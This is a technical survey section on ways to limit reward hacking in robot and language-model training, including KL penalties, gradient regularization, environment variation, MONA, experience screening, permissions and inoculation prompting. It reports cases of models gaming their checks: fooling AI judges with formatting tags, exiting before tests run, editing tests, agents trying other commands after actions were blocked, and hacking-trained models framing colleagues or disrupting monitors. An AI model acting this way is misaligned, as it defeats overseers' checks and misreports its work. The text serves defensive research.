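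## Mitigations that limit the policy or vary its environment

Engineers often can't repair a reward because they don't know what is wrong with it or can't afford more accurate evaluations. They can still make exploits harder to reach or less rewarding by limiting how the policy changes or by varying its training conditions. Most of these methods require no knowledge of the particular exploit, but they don't correct the flaw in the reward.

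### Staying near the starting policy

The KL penalty lowers a policy's reward for making any behavior much more common than it was at the start. It therefore protects best against exploits that the starting policy almost never produces. Suppose an exploit scores 1.0, an honest attempt scores 0.6, and the penalty's strength $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of the exploit grow by a factor of $e^{0.4/0.1}$, or about 55, under the reweighting formula for this kind of training. An exploit that began in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts ends up in about 5% of them, but one that began in 10% ends up in 86%.

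In the drawer experiment, the exploit already appeared in 16.6% of the warm-start policy's rollouts. Luo and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from this starting point at four stages of training on Robometer. They did the same for training on a corrected reward, which multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels. The table gives the distance (KL divergence per decision) and the changes in percentage points.

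| Training iterations | Robometer: distance | Success | Wrong object | Corrected reward: distance | Success | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 1.80 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Under Robometer, wrong-object failures increased at every stage as the policy moved farther. Stopping after 10 iterations would have reduced these failures by 3.1 points but also reduced success by 7.3 points. With the corrected reward, the policy moved slightly farther but wrong-object failures fell slightly, so distance alone doesn't cause the exploit.

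These runs had no penalty on total distance, so they show only what stopping early would do. Luo's team used a KL penalty in the GRPO runs that trained only a selector over 24 noise patterns, but wrong-object failures still rose to more than 80% of rollouts. The penalty was weak because its strength was 0.04, which limited it to at most $0.04 \times \ln 24$, or about 0.13, while the algorithm rescaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1. A stronger penalty would probably have limited the exploit by limiting learning in general.

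For language models, how much the penalty helps depends on how easily a policy can fool the verifier. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained small Qwen models with several kinds of reward. The first column of results shows how often an AI judge preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to reference answers. The other two columns show a 1.5-billion-parameter model's real accuracy on school mathematics problems.

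| Training | Reward model: win rate | Answer checker: accuracy | AI judge as reward: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The AI judge in the last column could see the correct answer to every problem, but small models trained without a KL penalty still learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented most of the damage. With the answer checker, the penalty made almost no difference to this model and lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. This is consistent with the recent tendency of some developers to drop the penalty for tasks with programmed checks.

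Gradient regularization limits how steeply the reward changes instead of how far the policy moves. Let $J(\phi)$ be the average reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$. Training maximizes

$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$,

where the gradient $\nabla J$ measures how sharply the reward responds to small changes in the parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two changes in behavior would each raise the reward by 1, one along a slope of 1 and the other along a slope of 10. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the penalties on the way up are 0.01 and 1, so the steep climb costs as much as it gains.

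The reasoning is that a good answer should stay good when it changes slightly, so a sharp peak in the reward probably reflects an error in the verifier. In Ackermann's runs without a penalty, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge. The method adds little to training time. In one experiment, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

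Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method, gradient regularization, could favor a reward's errors where those errors cover a broad range of behavior. The drawer exploit may be such a case, since Robometer tends to give high scores to rollouts that open either drawer. Ackermann and colleagues tested only language models, although their theory assumes continuous actions, which suits motor commands better than text. Gradient regularization could plausibly help robots whose reward models have narrow errors, but it probably wouldn't prevent the drawer exploit.

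Keeping a policy close to its starting point also preserves any exploits it already has. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions, about 1.2% of the total, from their fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other method they tried. In Luo's stacking task, the starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. The equivalent step would be to remove those demonstrations, but the experiment didn't test this.

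A strong KL penalty can also suppress useful new behaviors. Li and colleagues trained their robot without a KL penalty, and it learned to push the can. With a strong penalty, it would probably have kept grasping the can, whether or not the designers objected to pushing.

### Varying the environment

Domain randomization makes an exploit a poor strategy if it works under only some of the training conditions. For example, if engineers train a walking robot in a simulator with three friction settings, a sliding gait may do very well at the lowest setting, while a stepping gait does reasonably well at all three.

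| Friction | Sliding gait | Stepping gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.0 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.6 | 0.6 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.8 | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| Average | 1.3 m | 1.4 m |

Training only at a friction of 0.4 selects the sliding gait, which would barely move the robot on a real floor with a friction of 0.7. Training on all three settings selects the stepping gait, but this protection fails if sliding covers enough distance at one setting. For example, if sliding covered 4.0 m at the lowest setting, its average would be 1.63 m and training would select it again. Engineers could avoid this by ranking gaits by their worst result instead of their average.

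Randomization does not stop a policy from exploiting an error that is present in every setting. For example, changing the friction of the floor would not have stopped the hide-and-seek agents from riding on boxes.

Varying the scene can also remove an exploit of a flawed reward. Luo's stacking policy learned to leave the decoy alone when half of the training used a blue decoy instead of a near-red one. Averaged over the two decoy colors, stacking the decoy earned only about 0.45 from Robometer, compared with 0.67 for stacking the target. The change worked because the policy chose cubes mostly by position. A policy that distinguished the colors better might have kept stacking the decoy when it was near-red.

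For language models, the closest equivalents are new test inputs for every attempt and Helff and colleagues' renamed logic puzzles. So variation has worked in both settings against exploits that depend on particular details.

Some coding exploits work whatever the tests contain, so varying the test inputs doesn't prevent them. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a language model on coding problems where a program could exit with a success code before any test ran. Their control runs used a version of the environment with the known gaps patched.

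Varying the sandbox might help against exploits that depend on a particular file path or test program. But an agent can inspect its sandbox and cheat only where cheating works. A robot that sensed friction could do the same, sliding where friction is 0.4 and stepping elsewhere. This would be harmless on a real floor with a friction of 0.7. Selective cheating by a coding agent would be more dangerous, because many real projects keep their tests where an agent can edit them.

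### Uncertain predictions and long horizons

MOPO's penalty for uncertain predictions replaces the reward $r$ with

$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$,

where $u$ estimates the uncertainty of the prediction after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an imagined grasp earns 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.6, and a more familiar one earns 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, they earn 0.4 and 0.6, so training favors the familiar grasp. Like an ensemble of reward models, MOPO's networks offer no protection when they all make the same mistake.

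Shorter imagined rollouts leave less time for errors to build up. Jiang and colleagues scored how visibly their generated videos differed from real ones, and the score (lower is better) was 0.047 for 128-frame videos and 0.091 for 512-frame videos. This is consistent with the theoretical result that an imperfect simulator is safe only up to a certain horizon.

To start a rollout near a likely failure, Jiang's team gives the generator five recorded images, one from the beginning of the attempt and four from just before the critical moment. The team picks one critical moment per task, based on where the starting policy usually has difficulty. The training objective divides each rollout's weight by its number of steps up to the first success, so each step of a short rollout has more influence.

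The full system, which includes other safeguards, also raised average success on three tasks from 15.5% to 28.9% on a physical arm with noisy position estimates, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) proposes combining a short imagined horizon with staying near the pretrained policy, but does not yet report results.

For language models, uncertainty penalties and shorter rollouts would matter only where training simulates something, such as a customer. Developers could start practice conversations from the middle of recorded ones, so the simulated customer has fewer turns in which to drift. This is plausible, but the experiments described here did not test it.

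With a long horizon, a policy may also set up an exploit several steps in advance, even when every prediction is correct. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA in 2025 to prevent this. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits each step only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the overseer expects the step to be.

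Suppose a coding model writes tests and then a program to pass them. Weak tests lead to a later reward of 1.0 and strict ones to 0.5, so ordinary training encourages weak tests. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count toward the test-writing step. If the overseer rates strict tests 0.9 and weak ones 0.3, training encourages strict tests.

Farquhar's team tested MONA on language models and in a grid puzzle. MONA doesn't stop exploits that take a single step, and it keeps the policy from learning good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance. On a robot, nobody could sensibly approve individual motor commands, but a person or a model could approve larger steps such as reaching for a particular drawer. That would catch the wrong-drawer mistake only if the overseer could tell the drawers apart, which Robometer often can't.

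### Screening new experience

Opryshko and colleagues limit what a policy learns from. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, begins with a set of experiences that contain no exploits. From these, one network learns to predict rewards and another learns to predict long-term value. Then, whenever the robot receives a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, the software does the following:

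1. It makes two copies of the policy and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both copies and scores them with the current networks, which stay fixed during the comparison.
3. It keeps the new experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

The score for a rollout of $n$ steps is

$\displaystyle\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n)$,

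where $\hat R$ is the predicted reward, $\hat Q$ the predicted value of everything after the last step, and $\gamma$ here the discount on later rewards. An unexpected bonus can't raise the score directly, because the score uses the reward that the network predicted before it learned about the bonus.

If these scores are never off by more than $\epsilon$, the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than $2\epsilon$. For example, suppose $\epsilon$ is 1 and true performance is 10 for the copy without the experience and 6 for the copy with it. The first copy then scores at least 9 and the second at most 7, so the method rejects the experience. If the second copy's true performance were 9, it could score 10 while the first scored 9, and the method could wrongly accept the experience.

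Opryshko's team tested the method in four grid puzzles and three simulated robot tasks. Two of the robot tasks had the planted sensor malfunctions, and the third had a hidden button worth 50 points. In all seven, the final policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while standard algorithms learned the exploits. On the robot tasks, it also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the initial data, so the method still allowed real improvement.

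The main requirement is clean initial data. Random movements were enough for the robots because those movements rarely triggered the planted bonuses, but the puzzles needed special versions without the exploit. The drawer policy would be a poor candidate because its initial rollouts already included failures that involved the wrong object but scored highly, and the networks would learn to assign them high value. The checks also need a way to run both copies, and most of the experiments used the simulator itself for this.

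The same idea could plausibly work for language models, but it would take far more compute. Each check would require training two copies of a large model, so developers would probably have to screen whole batches of answers at once. Common algorithms such as GRPO also lack a value network, so developers would need to add one.

### Hard limits on actions

A torque cap limits motor commands to a set level. A safety filter replaces a dangerous command with the closest safe one. For example, it might slow an arm so that it can always stop before reaching a person. If the arm brakes at 5 m/s² and is a distance $d$ from the person, its highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times d}$, which is 1 m/s at 10 cm.

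Limits on a policy's actions make an exploit less harmful but don't correct the reward. For example, the simulated pancake robot was rewarded for how long the pancake stayed in the air. A pancake thrown at 6 m/s rises 1.8 m and stays up for about 1.2 seconds. Capping the throw at 2 m/s would reduce this to 20 cm and 0.4 seconds, but the robot would still earn the most reward by throwing as hard as possible.

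A force limit prevents exploits that require exceeding it, but it doesn't stop a policy from opening the wrong drawer, which takes about the same force as opening the right one.

For software agents, the closest equivalent to a torque cap is a set of permissions. Developers can reduce exploits by making test files read-only or cutting off network access. But a motor controller can enforce its cap in hardware that the policy cannot change, whereas permissions are enforced in software, and an agent may find a way around them. Rogero reports that agents blocked from one way of cheating often look for another. For instance, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried other commands. Hard limits work in both settings, but developers have to keep checking those on capable software agents.

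### Inoculation prompting

Another approach is to tell a language model during training that an exploit is allowed, then remove that instruction before use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced this for supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting*. When their training data contained code that worked only on the given test cases, they changed the prompts to ask for such code. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behavior and kept most of the useful skills.

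One explanation is that the instruction reduces how much the model has to change. Suppose a model hard-codes outputs 2% of the time by default and 90% of the time when asked to. Training it to hard-code every time requires a large change under an ordinary prompt but only a small one under a prompt that requests hard-coding. With the smaller change, less of the habit carries over to other prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the behavior before training also gave better protection, which fits this explanation. However, Rogero says the reasons the method works are poorly understood.

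Khalifa's team tried it in reinforcement learning on their arithmetic puzzles. Cheating almost disappeared once they removed the instruction, but the model's honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. Telling the model not to change the tests worked worse. A strict version of that instruction stopped the cheating but reduced honest success to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. A penalty for detected cheating preserved honest performance better, but it requires a detector.

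Inoculation can also keep a model that is rewarded for an exploit from learning other misconduct. Jose and Stastny tested this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. In some runs the prompt added "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Models trained to cheat without such a prompt became more likely to frame a colleague or disrupt a monitor. Inoculated models also cheated, but their overall misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the training setup.

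Putting the same message into training documents did not work. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favorably of hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Documents could teach the model to link hacking with something new, such as a particular ethical view, but they did not reliably override its existing link between hacking and misconduct.

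The protection can also depend on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models that look safe after inoculation can still misbehave when the prompt contains certain cues. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), these cues include harmless instructions and even ones that mean the opposite of the training prompt. The same paper found that the behavior returned more strongly when a prompt produced an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could easily miss this misbehavior. Both papers study misconduct learned from fine-tuning examples, so the effect could be stronger or weaker after reinforcement learning.

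Inoculation prompting can't work on a robot controller that takes no instructions, such as the policy in the drawer experiment, which received only observations while the instruction went to the reward model. A VLA policy does take instructions, so engineers could tell it during training that any drawer will do, then ask for the middle one afterward. This would work only if the policy's behavior depends on which drawer the instruction names.

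The positive and negative tags in Amin and colleagues' robot training work similarly, but someone or something has to judge each action before tagging it, so an exploit that fools the judge gets the positive tag. Inoculation doesn't require anyone to identify which rollouts cheated, which would be its main advantage if it worked on robots.
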